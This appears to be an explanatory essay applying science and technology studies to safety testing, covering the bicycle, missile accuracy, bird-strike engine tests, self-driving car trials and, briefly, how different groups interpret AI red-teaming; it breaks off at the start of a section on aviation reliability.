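# How Society Shapes the Safety Testing of New Technologies, from Crash Tests to AI Red-Teaming

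## What does it mean to say that safety practices are socially shaped?

Science and technology studies (STS) is the study of how people make scientific knowledge and technologies, and how these and society affect each other. Its researchers have written about missiles, jet engines, cars, drug trials and, more recently, artificial intelligence. They use the term "social shaping" for the influence of groups, institutions, money and values on the form of a technology or practice. That influence extends to the tests people use to judge whether a technology is safe.

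Even a frontal crash test is socially shaped, because people decide how to run it and what counts as passing. Engineers run a car into a barrier at a fixed speed with a dummy at the wheel. Sensors in the dummy record the forces on the head, chest and legs, and the engineers compare the readings with set limits. Opinions don't affect the physics, but somebody chose the speed, and a car that protects its driver at one speed may fail at a higher one. Somebody also decided whether the whole front of the car or only one corner should hit the barrier, which changes which parts of the structure bear the load. A dummy with the build of an average man gives no reading for a small woman or a child. The limit on chest compression separates an acceptable risk of injury from an unacceptable one, and no instrument can show where to set it. The test doesn't cover pedestrians at all. There may be good engineering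 reasons for every one of these decisions, but different people might still have made them differently.

A safety practice is a regular way of finding, judging or reducing the dangers of a technology, such as a crash test, an inspection or an accident investigation. A test is a trial that people stage to learn how something will behave in ordinary use. The sociology of testing studies how far test results support such predictions. In adversarial testing, the testers deliberately try to make a system fail, as an opponent would. Red-teaming is adversarial testing by people or programs assigned the role of opponent. The name comes from American war games during the Cold War, in which some members of the military played the Soviet side (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*). For AI, red-teaming usually means trying to elicit harmful behaviour from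 a model, such as hateful or biased answers, before its users do.

### Pinch and Bijker's programme

The most influential method for studying such choices is the social construction of technology, or SCOT. Its founding text, *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* by the sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984), takes from the sociology of science the rule that accepted and rejected beliefs should be explained in the same way. For example, physicists came to accept X-rays and to reject N-rays, a supposed radiation of the early 1900s. Under this rule, a sociologist may not explain the acceptance of X-rays by their being real and the rejection of N-rays by prejudice. Applied to machines, the rule bars sociologists from explaining a design's success by saying that it worked, since this explains nothing if the people involved disagreed about what working meant.

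An analyst begins by identifying the relevant social groups. A group may be an organisation, such as an army or a company, or a set of people who have never met, but its members must share an understanding of what the technology is for and what is wrong with it. Something counts as a problem only if some group sees it as one, so the list of groups determines which problems the analyst considers. The analyst then looks for rival solutions to each problem.

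Interpretive flexibility means that different groups can reasonably see the same technology or result in different ways. Pinch and Bijker first illustrate it with an example from physics. In 1975 Henry Hill, a physicist at the University of Arizona, made measurements that seemed to show the Sun oscillating at several frequencies. By 1978 six other groups had looked for the oscillations and reported finding none. Hill replied that all the measurements were correct and that the theory his critics used to compare them was at fault. The critics thought the same numbers clearly refuted his claim. In technology, this flexibility also extends to design, because groups that see different problems in a machine will build it differently.

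Closure is the point at which the dispute ends and people take one version for granted. Pinch and Bijker describe two ways of reaching it. In rhetorical closure, an argument or result persuades people that no problem remains, whether or not it satisfies the specialists. Their example is a dispute that began in 1967, when Robert Dicke of Princeton claimed that the Sun bulges at its equator, a finding that threatened Einstein's theory of gravity. A later measurement, again by Hill, contradicted Dicke. Scientists cited it whenever the matter came up, and nobody explored its loopholes. Physicists at large found it more convincing than did the few who worked on the question. This matters for any safety test whose results reach a wide public, since the people who know its weaknesses best are rarely the ones who have to be convinced.

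The other route is redefinition, in which a group that did not accept a technology as the answer to one problem comes to accept it as the answer to another. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, compare this to the programmer's excuse that a bug is really a feature.

Last, the analyst connects the groups to wider society. A group's social and political situation shapes its values, which shape the meaning it gives to the technology, and that meaning influences the design. Pinch and Bijker spent only one paragraph on this step, which has drawn most of the later criticism.

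### The bicycle

Their main case is the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s and 1880s, the Ordinary or penny-farthing. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so its speed was v = ωr, where ω is the pedalling rate and r is the wheel's radius. A rider already pedalling as fast as possible could go faster only with a bigger wheel. One turn of the pedals carried a 56-inch wheel about 4.5 metres and a 40-inch wheel about 3.2 metres.

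The riders were mostly "young men of means and nerve" who wanted the machine for sport. They liked its height and speed, and makers who served them built larger wheels, up to the 56-inch Rudge Ordinary of 1892. Women and older men saw the machine as dangerous, because the rider sat almost directly above the centre of the front wheel, and a brick or a large stone in the road could stop the wheel dead and throw the rider over the handlebar. A later restatement of the programme, *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, adds that a woman's skirt could catch in the machine. Custom kept most women on tricycles in any case. In 1885 a magazine assured a young lady that riding a bicycle was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other way of getting to church. Anti-cyclists, who threw stones and pushed sticks into the wheels, were also part of the story,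 although they never rode.

Pinch and Bijker describe two machines in one object, the "macho" and the "unsafe", each of which led to its own line of designs. Designers of sporting machines raised the front wheel, while others tried to make the bicycle safer by lowering it, moving the saddle back or putting the small wheel in front. The safer designs included the Xtraordinary of 1878 and Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879, an ugly, low machine with a chain to the rear wheel. In hindsight, the Bicyclette is the ancestor of the modern bicycle, but it failed commercially, while some designs that now look like curiosities sold. Pinch and Bijker therefore treat the safety bicycle as the outcome of the nineteen years from 1879 to 1898, rather than as an invention of 1884. By 1898, people understood without explanation that a "safety bicycle" had low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond-shaped frame and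 air tyres.

Some bicycle makers tried to persuade the public that their machines were safe. An advertisement for the Facile, whose front wheel measured 40 or 42 inches, promised "almost absolute safety", though engineers of the day knew that the machine's height and the rider's forward position were still hazards. Pinch and Bijker count this as an attempt at rhetorical closure, which means convincing people that a problem has been solved, whether or not it has.

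The air tyre is an example of redefinition. Dunlop and its other promoters offered it as a solution to vibration, a serious problem on bicycles with small wheels. Sporting cyclists rode high-wheelers, which did not have this problem, so they had no use for the tyre. The public found the fat tyres comical, and most engineers thought them a monstrosity. A reviewer of the Stanley cycle exhibition feared that they would slip on muddy roads and make the low bicycle more dangerous. Then somebody fitted them to a racing bicycle. The crowd laughed at it until it outpaced every rival. Handicappers soon had to give high-wheelers a considerable start, and before long no serious racer would compete without air tyres. Both sporting cyclists and the public accepted the tyre once they saw it as a way of going fast.

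Pinch and Bijker point out that a race is a kind of test, and this one settled a good deal. They also note that someone could have objected that a smooth track is a poor guide to ordinary roads, or that speed is not what matters most in a bicycle. The reviewer's worry was about grip in mud, a safety question that a race on a prepared track could not answer. Pinch and Bijker write that how the engineers changed their minds is "another story" and do not tell it, though it is the part that matters most to anyone interested in safety. The history is also disputed. In 2002 the cycling historian Nick Clayton challenged its accuracy, and Bijker and Pinch published a reply. The case works best as an illustration of what to look for.

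### The same steps applied to red-teaming

A safety practice can be analyzed in the same way as the bicycle. AI red-teaming is a good example because people still disagree about what it is. The relevant groups appear in the essay by Gillespie and colleagues at Microsoft Research. AI developers present red-teaming as proof that they act responsibly. Regulators count on it to protect against harm. Business customers want chatbots that do not invent facts. Some critics call it "security theater", a performance that covers for reckless releases, while others fear that policing the models will produce "woke AI".

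These groups interpret the same exercise differently. If testers get a model to produce insults and the company then blocks the method they used, the developer sees a fault found and fixed, the first critic sees a company advertising its diligence, and the second sees censorship. The groups would also design the exercise differently. A group worried about stolen data will hire security specialists to attack the system, while a group worried about prejudice needs testers who can recognise it, and the two teams will find different faults.

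The evidence for closure in AI red-teaming is mixed. Gillespie and colleagues found the boundaries of the practice so unsettled that writers did not agree on whether to hyphenate its name. Yet companies were already announcing that red-teamers had tested their products before release, which can reassure the public much as the Facile's advertisement was meant to. The practice has also been redefined as an answer to a new problem. In computer security, red teams broke into systems, but in AI the term also covers provoking a model into saying things it should not. Wider society shapes the practice by giving companies financial and regulatory reasons to set up red teams quickly. The essay draws on its authors' observations and related research rather than a dedicated study of red teams, so it is better evidence that these views exist than of how common they are.

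### Two neighbouring approaches

SCOT is one of several social constructivist approaches. Philip Brey's *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* (1997) distinguishes strong from mild social constructivism and counts actor-network theory as another variety.

"Social shaping" is the looser and broader label. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman made it current with a 1985 collection, *The Social Shaping of Technology*, which argued against technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts. Work under this label follows no fixed sequence of steps and need not start from the meanings that groups attach to a technology. It can also explain technology by costs, state policy, the organisation of work and relations between men and women. *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (Bijker and Law 1992) gives the example of the Cypress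 Structure, a double-deck stretch of the Nimitz Highway in Oakland, California, which collapsed in an earthquake in October 1989 and crushed motorists between its decks. Its concrete pillars had vertical steel rods but no spiral ones. Engineers knew this and worried about it, but the authorities had put off proposals to strengthen the pillars for lack of money, which resulted from political decisions about taxes and electoral priorities. This explanation rests on a budget and doesn't require groups to disagree about what a highway means. SCOT in its original form had little room for explanations of this kind.

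SCOT explains a technology by social groups. In actor-network theory, Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law, its main developers, do not take those groups as given. They describe people and things in the same terms, as elements of a network that can hold together or break down. On this view, the crash-test dummy, the barrier, the regulation and the engineer all help to produce the verdict "safe", and a failure of the dummy's sensors disrupts the network as much as the regulator's resignation would. The approach is good at showing how much equipment and paperwork a test result depends on, but it makes it harder to say which element caused what. Klein and Kleinman make a similar criticism of Bijker's later description of technology and society as a "seamless web", arguing that an analyst who will not separate the two even temporarily cannot say how one affected the other.

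### What "constructed" does and does not claim

The philosopher Hacking (1999), in *The Social Construction of What?*, advises asking why people call something "socially constructed" before asking what the phrase means. They usually want to challenge the appearance that the thing was inevitable, though to many readers the phrase sounds like "made up". Someone who calls X socially constructed holds at least that X need not have existed, or need not be as it is, because events and social forces that could have gone differently brought it about. Many add that X is bad and that the world would be better if people abolished or transformed it, but those claims need their own arguments. A person can think that a crash-test dummy might have had another build and also think that the test has saved many lives.

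Hacking also separates local claims from sweeping ones. One local claim is that the people who designed a crash test chose its speed partly for social reasons. Someone can accept this without believing that deceleration is a matter of opinion. A socially constructed thing can also be real to the people it affects. Hacking's example is anorexia, which flourishes only in some places and times and must be partly a social construction in any ordinary sense of the phrase, but is no less an affliction for the young women who suffer from it.

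A test shaped by society can still detect real faults. If the designers of a crash test had chosen a different speed or dummy, they would have found other faults and missed some of those they did find. The Nimitz Freeway's pillars were weak regardless of California's budget, but politics determined whether anyone would pay to fix them.

Pinch and Bijker went further, writing that there is nothing special about scientific knowledge and that sociologists should look for the reasons people accept a claim in the social world rather than the natural one. Bijker later treated this relativism as a rule of method, with no commitment about what exists. The rule is useful because it stops historians from assuming that the winning design or the surviving test was bound to win. As a claim about the world, relativism would be hard to reconcile with their own best case, the bicycle. A stone in the road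 threw riders over the handlebar whichever group they belonged to, and the groups disagreed about whether that was a defect in the machine or part of the sport.

### Objections and replies

One criticism of the method is that it misses relevant groups. In a 1995 book, Bijker suggests that researchers "roll a snowball" to find these groups by interviewing a few participants, asking them who else matters, and then repeating the process with those people. Klein and Kleinman object that the interviews will not reveal a group that participants have shut out or never noticed, or the reasons for its absence. They point out that the account of the bicycle changed as more groups were included. The 1984 version focuses mainly on two sets of potential riders, while Bijker's later version gives manufacturers a larger part and brings in Parliament. Bijker answered that researchers must use judgement about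 whom to include. That is reasonable, but it concedes that the participants' own list is not enough. Leaving a group out could be serious in a study of a safety test, because testers do not always think to mention the people exposed to the danger.

Stewart Russell raised the problem early, in a 1986 response to Pinch and Bijker. STS Infrastructures' *The social construction of technological systems*, a summary on a website for scholars in the field, reports that Russell accepted the general idea of social construction but held that a relativist approach overlooks people outside the dominant ways of thinking. He preferred labour process theory, which studies how employers organise and control work. Russell also pointed out, as Klein and Kleinman discuss, that a "group" may be a mixed collection of people for whom somebody claims to speak. "Consumers" in a debate over car safety would probably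 be an example.

The political theorist Langdon Winner extended this criticism in 1993. He thought the social construction of technology (SCOT) approach portrayed society as pluralist, with many groups bargaining toward agreement on roughly equal terms. Real groups differ in money, legal rights and access, and some are excluded from the bargaining altogether. Winner also complained that scholars absorbed in the origins of technologies had lost interest in how those technologies affect people once they are in use. This second criticism would be serious for a study of safety testing, because an account of how a committee agreed on a crash test is of limited use if it leaves out who was hurt in cars that passed.

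In their published reply to Russell, Pinch and Bijker said they had "no serious quarrel with his general approach" (quoted in STS Infrastructures' *Science, relativism and the new sociology of technology*), since both sides wanted to explain how society shapes the content of technology. But they defended their method of tracing a technology through variation and selection, which Russell had criticised for leaving out the variants that never appear. In another extract on STS Infrastructures, they said that once they had given up the idea of a single line of progress, they found it useful to follow several paths of development and the problems that each posed for particular groups. This explains why their method improves on an account of steady progress, but it does not fully answer Russell's objection, because a design or a test that nobody had the means to propose leaves little trace for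 a historian to follow.

Later work tried to add what was missing. Bijker's 1995 book introduced the technological frame, the shared set of goals, theories, rules of thumb and model examples through which a group approaches a technology. The frame includes testing procedures, so a group's usual way of testing limits what it will recognise as a fault. Ronald Kline and Pinch's 1996 study of cars in the American countryside showed how gender roles affected who redesigned them. Men, as the accepted technical experts, converted cars into mobile sources of power, while women drove them but had no part in redesigning them. Paul Rosen's *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* connected the bikes' constant redesign to the flexible manufacturing that spread from the mid-1970s. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg has joined case studies of design to a political critique of technological society, an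 approach named in the title of Feenberg's *Critical Constructivism*.

Klein and Kleinman wanted to revise SCOT more thoroughly. In their view, it reports that one group's meaning prevailed but cannot explain why. Bijker notes that the Edison Company's patents gave it a strong position in electric lighting, but he does not ask what makes a patent powerful or who can afford to defend one. Klein and Kleinman propose starting with structures, meaning the formal and informal rules that determine how resources are distributed and set limits before any bargaining begins. Suppose a committee that writes a crash test meets on weekdays in a distant city, and members pay their own fares. Car makers would send engineers to every meeting, while an association of injured pedestrians might attend one a year. An observer who recorded only what the members said would find a consensus, but would have to look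 at the travel costs to understand it.

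## Why can a test not settle by itself whether a technology is safe?

Even if every group with an interest in a crash test were on the committee and agreed on the speed, the barrier and the dummy, they would still have to decide what a laboratory crash implies for crashes on the road. The test car is new, the dummy sits upright, and nobody has braked or swerved. Sensors can record the force on the dummy's chest precisely, but not how closely the test resembles a crash on a wet road at night.

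### Projection

Trevor Pinch, who co-wrote the bicycle study, addressed this problem in a 1993 essay on testing that the sociologists Marres and Stark (2020) call canonical in *Put to the Test*. Pinch uses the word "projection" for inferring how something will behave in use from how it behaved in a test. Projection depends on a judgement that the test and the use are alike in the ways that matter. No two situations are alike in every way, so somebody has to decide which differences to ignore.

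When an engine keeps running throughout a test, engineers can conclude that it will keep running in flight only if they assume that flight resembles the test in every respect that affects whether an engine runs. Instruments can establish what the engine did on the test stand, but engineers must judge from theory, experience and custom whether that assumption holds. A critic who accepts every reading can therefore still reject the conclusion that the engine will keep running in flight.

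Pinch distinguished three kinds of test. Engineers carry out prospective tests before a technology goes into service, and project the results forward to its future use. Current tests check a technology already in use, as when a sound engineer counts "one, two, three" into a microphone before a concert. Investigators carry out retrospective tests after a failure, as they did with the rubber seals of the space shuttle Challenger, and project the results back to the conditions of the failure. In all three, the judgement that test conditions are like real ones can be wrong, as a microphone that works in an empty hall may produce feedback when the band plays.

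Most projection is routine. *Testing in the Wild*, by Rooksby, Rouncefield and Sommerville, describes a small software company testing a server that had to send one message to many mobile devices. The programmers guessed that their customer had about 1,000 users. Five people took part in the test, each simulating 1,000 connections from an office computer, so they began with 5,000 messages. When that worked, they doubled the number. The size of the test therefore depended partly on how many people were free that day, and its result holds for the customer only if simulated connections behave like real phones.

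### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins had already found a similar difficulty in physics. In the late 1960s the American physicist Joseph Weber used large aluminium bars to look for gravitational waves, and reported far more of them than theory allowed. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. To decide who was right, physicists needed to know which detectors were good. A good detector registers gravitational waves when they are present and nothing when they are not, but physicists were relying on the detectors to find out whether the waves were present. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress.

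The circle does not arise when people already agree on what success looks like. Collins had also studied scientists who built a powerful type of laser, which they knew worked when it could vaporise concrete. Nobody had an equally clear sign that a gravitational-wave detector worked. Weber's critics tried to calibrate the detectors by sending known electrical pulses into the bars and comparing how well the detectors picked them up. Collins pointed out that this assumes a pulse affects the bar much as a gravitational wave would, which is again a judgement of similarity.

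The philosopher Allan Franklin objected that physicists had better reasons for rejecting Weber's claim than Collins allowed. For example, Weber had reported signals that arrived at two laboratories at the same moment, but the time zones had been mixed up and the matching signals were about four hours apart. Franklin's objection is a good one, because although a determined person can always question one more assumption, some results need so many excuses that hardly anyone keeps defending them.

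People must also decide how close a result has to come to a prediction. Descartes Agonistes' *The Politics of Testing* (2020), a textbook chapter by John Schuster, illustrates this with Galileo's law that the distance a body falls is proportional to the square of the time. Schuster made up measurements of about the accuracy Galileo could have achieved with a ball, a sloping plane and a water clock:

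| Distance | Predicted time squared | Measured time squared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.81 | −19% |
| 4 | 4 | 4.88 | +22% |
| 9 | 9 | 8.24 | −8% |
| 16 | 16 | 15.44 | −4% |

The average gap is 13 per cent. It falls to 10 per cent if the experimenter discards the second trial as a bad one, and to 6 per cent if only the two longest rolls count. Nothing in these figures shows how small a gap must be to confirm the law. Friends of Galileo in Paris repeated the experiment, got gaps of similar size and did not accept them as confirmation.

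The regress applies to technology with little change. A good safety test passes safe designs and fails unsafe ones, but engineers run the test because they don't yet know which designs are safe. Later use of the technology usually helps them, because accidents expose some of the tests that were too easy. Nuclear missiles are an exception, since nobody has fought the war they were built for.

### Missile accuracy

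The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how Americans came to know the accuracy of their intercontinental missiles in a 1989 essay and the book *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). The Air Force fired test missiles from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California at Kwajalein, an atoll in the Marshall Islands about 4,200 miles away. The Pentagon had moved the inhabitants off Kwajalein Island. Marres and Stark recount that MacKenzie opens the essay with a journalist's description of the displaced islanders crowded on a tiny island two miles to the north, without a reliable water supply.

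Analysts express a missile's accuracy as its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads should land. If the misses follow the same bell curve in every direction, the share landing within a distance R is 1 − 2^(−(R/CEP)²). If tests suggested a CEP of 100 metres but the CEP in a war turned out to be 200 metres, only about 16 per cent of warheads would land within 100 metres of the target, instead of half. A buried missile silo can survive unless a warhead lands very close, so a modest error in predicting wartime accuracy from tests could cause a planned attack to fail.

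Critics gave several reasons to expect such an error. Test missiles flew west over the Pacific, but missiles fired in a war would fly north over the Arctic. Small irregularities in gravity along that route might push every warhead the same way, and the scatter of test shots at Kwajalein could not reveal this. Technicians also prepared test missiles carefully and launched them one at a time, whereas crews in a war would have to launch hundreds together, perhaps under attack, after the missiles had stood in their silos for years. Defenders replied that satellites had mapped the gravity field well enough to correct for the route. This may well have been true, but it meant judging the missiles' accuracy by a model of the Earth rather than by the test flights.

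The people who raised these doubts wanted different things. *Reading Response* (Loukissas, 2006), a commentary on the book for an MIT course, highlights MacKenzie's list of their causes. Some people used uncertainty about accuracy to argue for keeping manned bombers, while others used it to argue for cancelling the MX missile and adopting a less aggressive defence policy. People also used it to argue for radio guidance and for bigger warheads, which don't need to land so close to their targets.

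Most test results still went unchallenged. MacKenzie wrote that "logic" and "reality" were not enough to explain this, because a determined critic could always have found another difference between test and war. The explanation also required convention, in the form of a shared understanding among accredited specialists of what an adequate test was. While they kept to it, nobody inside the field had much reason to reopen the question. A more realistic test would also have been hard to arrange. In 1974 Congress refused to pay for a plan to launch missiles from working silos in Montana over people living further west. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere ruled out a full rehearsal with a live warhead.

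MacKenzie also noticed a pattern in who was sure of the results, and called it the certainty trough. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work of producing the knowledge, the line starts high with the engineers who build and test guidance systems and know what can go wrong. It dips for people who are committed to the missile programme but do not do the testing, such as managers and officers who rely on its figures. It rises again for outsiders who distrust the programme or favour a rival weapon. The dispute over the shape of the Sun fits part of this pattern, since the specialists were harder to convince than other physicists. The curve is a rough sketch of what MacKenzie heard in interviews, not a law, but it does give a reason to ask the people who ran a safety test about it, as well as those who quote the result.

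### Birds and jet engines

Jet engines are used daily, so their tests are more likely to be proved wrong. The sociologist John Downer has studied tests in which engineers fire dead birds into a running engine. In 1960 an airliner leaving Boston flew into a flock of starlings and crashed into the water, killing 62 people. In January 2009 Canada geese disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549, but its pilots landed it on the Hudson River in New York and everyone survived.

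*Epistemological Chicken* (Downer, 2009) describes how jet engines are tested for bird strikes. Engineers bolt the engine to an outdoor stand and open the throttle until the tips of the fan blades are moving at close to the speed of sound. They then use a compressed-air cannon to fire birds into it at 200 knots (370 km/h), roughly an airliner's speed at take-off and landing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, sets the numbers and the conditions for passing.

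| Birds | To pass, the engine must |
|---|---|
| One of 4 lb (1.8 kg) | not catch fire, not throw fragments through its casing, and still be possible to shut down |
| Up to eight of 1.5 lb (0.7 kg), in quick succession | meet the same conditions, lose no more than 25% of its thrust and keep running for five minutes |
| Up to sixteen of 3 oz (85 g), in quick succession | do the same as for the 1.5 lb birds |

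An engine that ingests the largest bird is therefore allowed to fail, provided that it fails safely. These figures come from an older standard, which Eschenfelder (2000) described in *Jet Engine Certification Standards* for the US Air Line Pilots Association. The FAA revised the standard later that year and raised the weight of the single large bird to as much as 8 lb, depending on the size of the engine's inlet.

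Even deciding whether an engine has passed can take judgement. If two birds hit the same blade and the engine fails, the FAA may call the strike "unrepresentative" and allow another attempt. In a revised version of the essay, Downer adds that an engine may have to repeat a test it has passed if the birds missed the points they were meant to hit. This comes close to Collins's circle, with people judging the test by its result. It isn't completely circular, because engineers can see where a bird struck without first deciding whether the engine is any good.

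A test should be representative, meaning that it closely resembles real use, and reproducible, meaning that others who repeat it get the same result, but these goals can conflict. The most realistic bird-strike test would be to fly an airliner into a flock of geese. No one could repeat it, because the next flock would have different birds in different places, so the FAA could not fairly compare different makers' engines. Firing eight birds of equal weight into an engine one after another is much easier to repeat, but critics doubt that it is much like meeting a flock.

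The choice of bird involves the same compromise. The FAA prefers freshly killed birds, since a frozen one may still contain ice if thawed badly or dry out if thawed too long. It specifies their weight but not their species, so a cheap chicken can be used in place of a gull or a duck. When Pratt & Whitney tested its PW4084 engine in the 1990s, it used an 8 lb turkey and four 2.5 lb ducks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Making Sure Engines Win in Aerial Battles With Birds*. Birds of equal weight can still differ in shape and density, which affect the size of the slice each blade cuts off. After one of its aircraft ingested a cormorant in 2004, American Airlines attributed the heavy damage to cormorants being "chunkier, meatier" than other birds. For one newer test, the FAA lets makers use an object instead of a bird. A moulded block would be the same every time, but someone would have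 to show that it breaks up as a real bird does.

In *AC 33.76-1B* (2023), its guidance to engine makers, the FAA asks them to identify a "critical impact parameter", the quantity that best captures how much damage a strike can do. For most modern airliner engines, this is the stress on the front edge of a fan blade. If a test departs from the plan, the FAA looks at how the change affected that quantity. The parameter thus specifies which likenesses matter. It puts the judgement Pinch describes into engineering terms that critics can examine, and it also directs attention toward the fan blades.

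### The pilots and the regulator

Eschenfelder mainly objected to the sizes of the test birds. Aircraft hit gulls most often, followed by ducks and other waterfowl. Common gulls and ducks weigh 2 to 3 lb and fly in large flocks, yet the heaviest birds in the volleys weighed 1.5 lb, about as much as a barred owl, which lives alone. A Canada goose weighs 8 to 15 lb, and the number living in the United States year-round had quadrupled since 1987. He wrote that no engine in the world was certified to keep running after taking in one such bird.

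Eschenfelder's argument about the number of birds was weaker. He and Downer both mention an airliner that left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas, far more than the sixteen small birds in the test. But those starlings could have hit any part of the aircraft, and an engine takes in only some of a flock. Eschenfelder also cites a computer model by Richard Budgey in which a large engine took in no more than nine starlings in 95 per cent of encounters, and he accepted that the small-bird test seemed about right. The model's figure for Canada geese was three, but the standard did not require any geese in the test.

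The FAA defended its choices in *Airworthiness Standards; Bird Ingestion* (2000), the notice that announced the revised rule. It had used records of birds entering engines over about 90 million flights, which it considered a good picture of what engines had met in service. It conceded that worse encounters could happen, but replied that the worst possible combination was "impossible to predict" and that no engine of the day could have survived it. When one commenter asked for a test with a single large bird of 12 to 15 lb, the FAA answered that 4 to 8 lb was reasonable for its aim of cutting the danger to a tenth.

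The FAA's target was a risk of no more than one hazardous event in 100 million flights. At that rate, 90 million flights would produce about one event, too few to check the target by counting. The FAA therefore calculated the chance that a twin-engined aircraft would lose power in both engines. It multiplied the rate at which birds enter both engines by the square of the share of such strikes that cause an engine to lose power. For example, if birds entered both engines once in a million flights, and one strike in 20 stopped an engine, the result would be 0.000001 × 0.05², or one double failure in 400 million flights. Squaring the share assumes that the engines fail independently, but two engines of the same design, flying into the same flock at the same speed, may well share a weakness.

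The sharpest disagreement was over speed. Critics of the test noted that aircraft are allowed to fly at 250 knots below 10,000 feet, and wanted the cannon to fire birds at that speed. The FAA answered that faster birds would make the test easier to pass, because 200 knots was more likely to produce the highest stress at the critical point on the blade. The pilots' association called this an unproven assumption. Writing in 2009, Downer thought that both sides ultimately relied on assumptions that nobody could test.

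After Flight 1549 hit geese and both its engine cores suffered major damage, the FAA admitted that its bird test did not fully show what it was meant to show about the core. A jet engine has a large fan at the front and a core behind it, where it compresses air and burns fuel. A fast-spinning fan flings the remains of a bird outward, away from the core, but more of the bird gets through at a lower fan speed or a higher airspeed. FAA's *Medium Flocking Bird Test at Climb Condition* (2023), another rule notice, explains that the existing test ran the engine at full take-off power, which was ideal for testing the fan but put less of the bird into the core. Flight 1549 met the geese at about 2,800 feet and 230 knots, with its fans at around 82 per cent. The FAA added a test in which a bird enters the core at 261 knots (250 on the pilot's airspeed indicator at 3,000 feet), with the fan at its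 lowest climbing speed.

So the FAA may have been right that 200 knots was hardest on the blades, but the higher speed mattered for a part of the engine that the dispute over blade stress had left out. The pilots won only in part, because the new test uses a medium-sized bird, not a goose, though the advisory group behind it judged that the faster bird would strike with about as much energy as a large one. The FAA had also begun to deal with larger flocking birds before the accident, through a 2007 amendment that added requirements for those above 2.5 lb (FAA, 2013). Accident investigators later asked the FAA to consider extending these requirements to engines with smaller inlets. A committee that included manufacturers and regulators checked the 2007 rule against service records for 2000 to 2009. According to the Aerospace Industries Association's *AIA Engine Bird Strike WG Report* (2025),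 large flocking birds had not entered more than one engine at a time significantly more often than the rule's designers had predicted.

### Does this make every test arbitrary?

If people must judge whether a test is good enough, they may seem free to reach any verdict they like. Loukissas complained that MacKenzie leaves the reader "trapped in the rhetoric of relativism", and added that if there is no way to compare rival interpretations of the material world, MacKenzie's own claims are as baseless as the engineers'.

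MacKenzie, as Loukissas quotes him, held that "the material world cannot simply be shaped at will". Schuster also insists that tests are real events, even though people have to settle what they mean. A convention can have good or bad reasons behind it. Because the FAA gave a reason for running the engine at full power, rather than choosing the setting arbitrarily, engineers could later work out which part of the engine the reason did not cover.

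The charge also treats passing and failing alike, although a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. If an engine bursts after taking in a 4 lb bird on a test stand, its designers would need a remarkable argument to show that it would survive the same thing in flight. If it survives the test, many conditions remain untested. Downer remarks that an engine painted blue differs slightly from a white one. Nobody believes that the colour matters, and it would be foolish to repeat the test for every shade, but engineers could be just as unconcerned about a difference that turns out to be important.

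How far people can dispute a test result depends on the evidence from later use. Airlines fly engines every day, and investigators can take a damaged one apart and compare it with the test. Such comparisons revealed the weakness of the core test, though the new rule took another fourteen years. Missile specialists had no such evidence, so they relied much more on convention. Downer calls the gap between laboratory and world "unbridgeable", and strictly speaking it is, because no test can rule out a difference that nobody has thought of. He also accepts that airliners routinely ingest birds with very little effect, but that record comes from service and could not have been established by tests alone.

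### Tests on public roads

In all these cases, a technology is tested in one place and used in another. Marres and Stark argue that this is often no longer true. They write that earlier researchers looked for social influences within the test, such as the conventions of missile engineers. Many tests now take place in streets, hospitals and online services, among people who may not know about them, and the testers change those places to run them. The navigation app Waze, for instance, sends some of its users into a forming traffic jam to measure it. Marres and Stark therefore want sociologists to study the effects of a test as well as whether its result is valid.

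Tests had spilled into society before, as their own example of nuclear weapons shows. Fallout from atmospheric explosions reached people far from any test site, and none of them could opt out. In 1958 a group of scientists and citizens in St. Louis began collecting children's milk teeth to measure how much radioactive strontium they contained. Children born in 1954 had four times as much as those born in 1951, and the findings helped the campaign for the 1963 test ban treaty.

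In their view, testers now alter ordinary surroundings on purpose, whereas the bomb-makers did so as a side effect. One of their examples is trials of self-driving cars on public roads. The company learns how its car copes with traffic, and the organisers also use the trial to get the public used to the idea. Other people can join in uninvited. The artist James Bridle laid a circle of salt on the ground, like a road marking, to trap a self-driving car. When a car reports the pedestrians it detects to a distant data centre, the street also becomes part of the test equipment, whether or not the pedestrians have agreed.

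Testing self-driving cars on public roads can kill bystanders. In March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Macrae (2021) discusses this and other fatal accidents with computer-guided cars. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated and found that the car's software did not account for people crossing outside a marked crossing. On a closed track, staff could have used a dummy on a bicycle and chosen where it crossed. The public road exposed the car to a case that its designers had left out.

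Marres and Stark ask whether Pinch's idea of a test as a stand-in for the world still applies when the test takes place in the world, and they expect the problem to persist. Road trials of self-driving cars support this expectation. The cars meet real traffic, but only in the places and months in which the company runs them, with the software they have at the time and often with a safety driver at the wheel. A company that has tested its cars on the wide, dry streets of Arizona still has to judge whether the results hold for Boston in the snow.

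## How did civil aviation become so safe if its tests prove so little?

Airliners do cope with Boston in the snow, and they very rarely crash because a part has failed. In 1929 there were 51 fatal commercial accidents, roughly one for every million miles flown. Downer (2017) calculates in *Book Review*, an appraisal of Carl Macrae's study of near misses, that the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year, or almost twenty a day.

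John Downer, who also studied the bird-strike tests, thinks this record should puzzle anyone who knows how little a test can prove. *Rational Accidents* (2024) argues that engineers should not be able to reach the near-perfect reliability that the most dangerous technologies require, yet airliners seem to have reached it. Before a new airliner carries any passengers, the FAA expects its manufacturer to show that each safety-critical system will average more than a billion flight hours before it fails (Downer 2017, *The Aviation Paradox*).

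### What a billion hours would take

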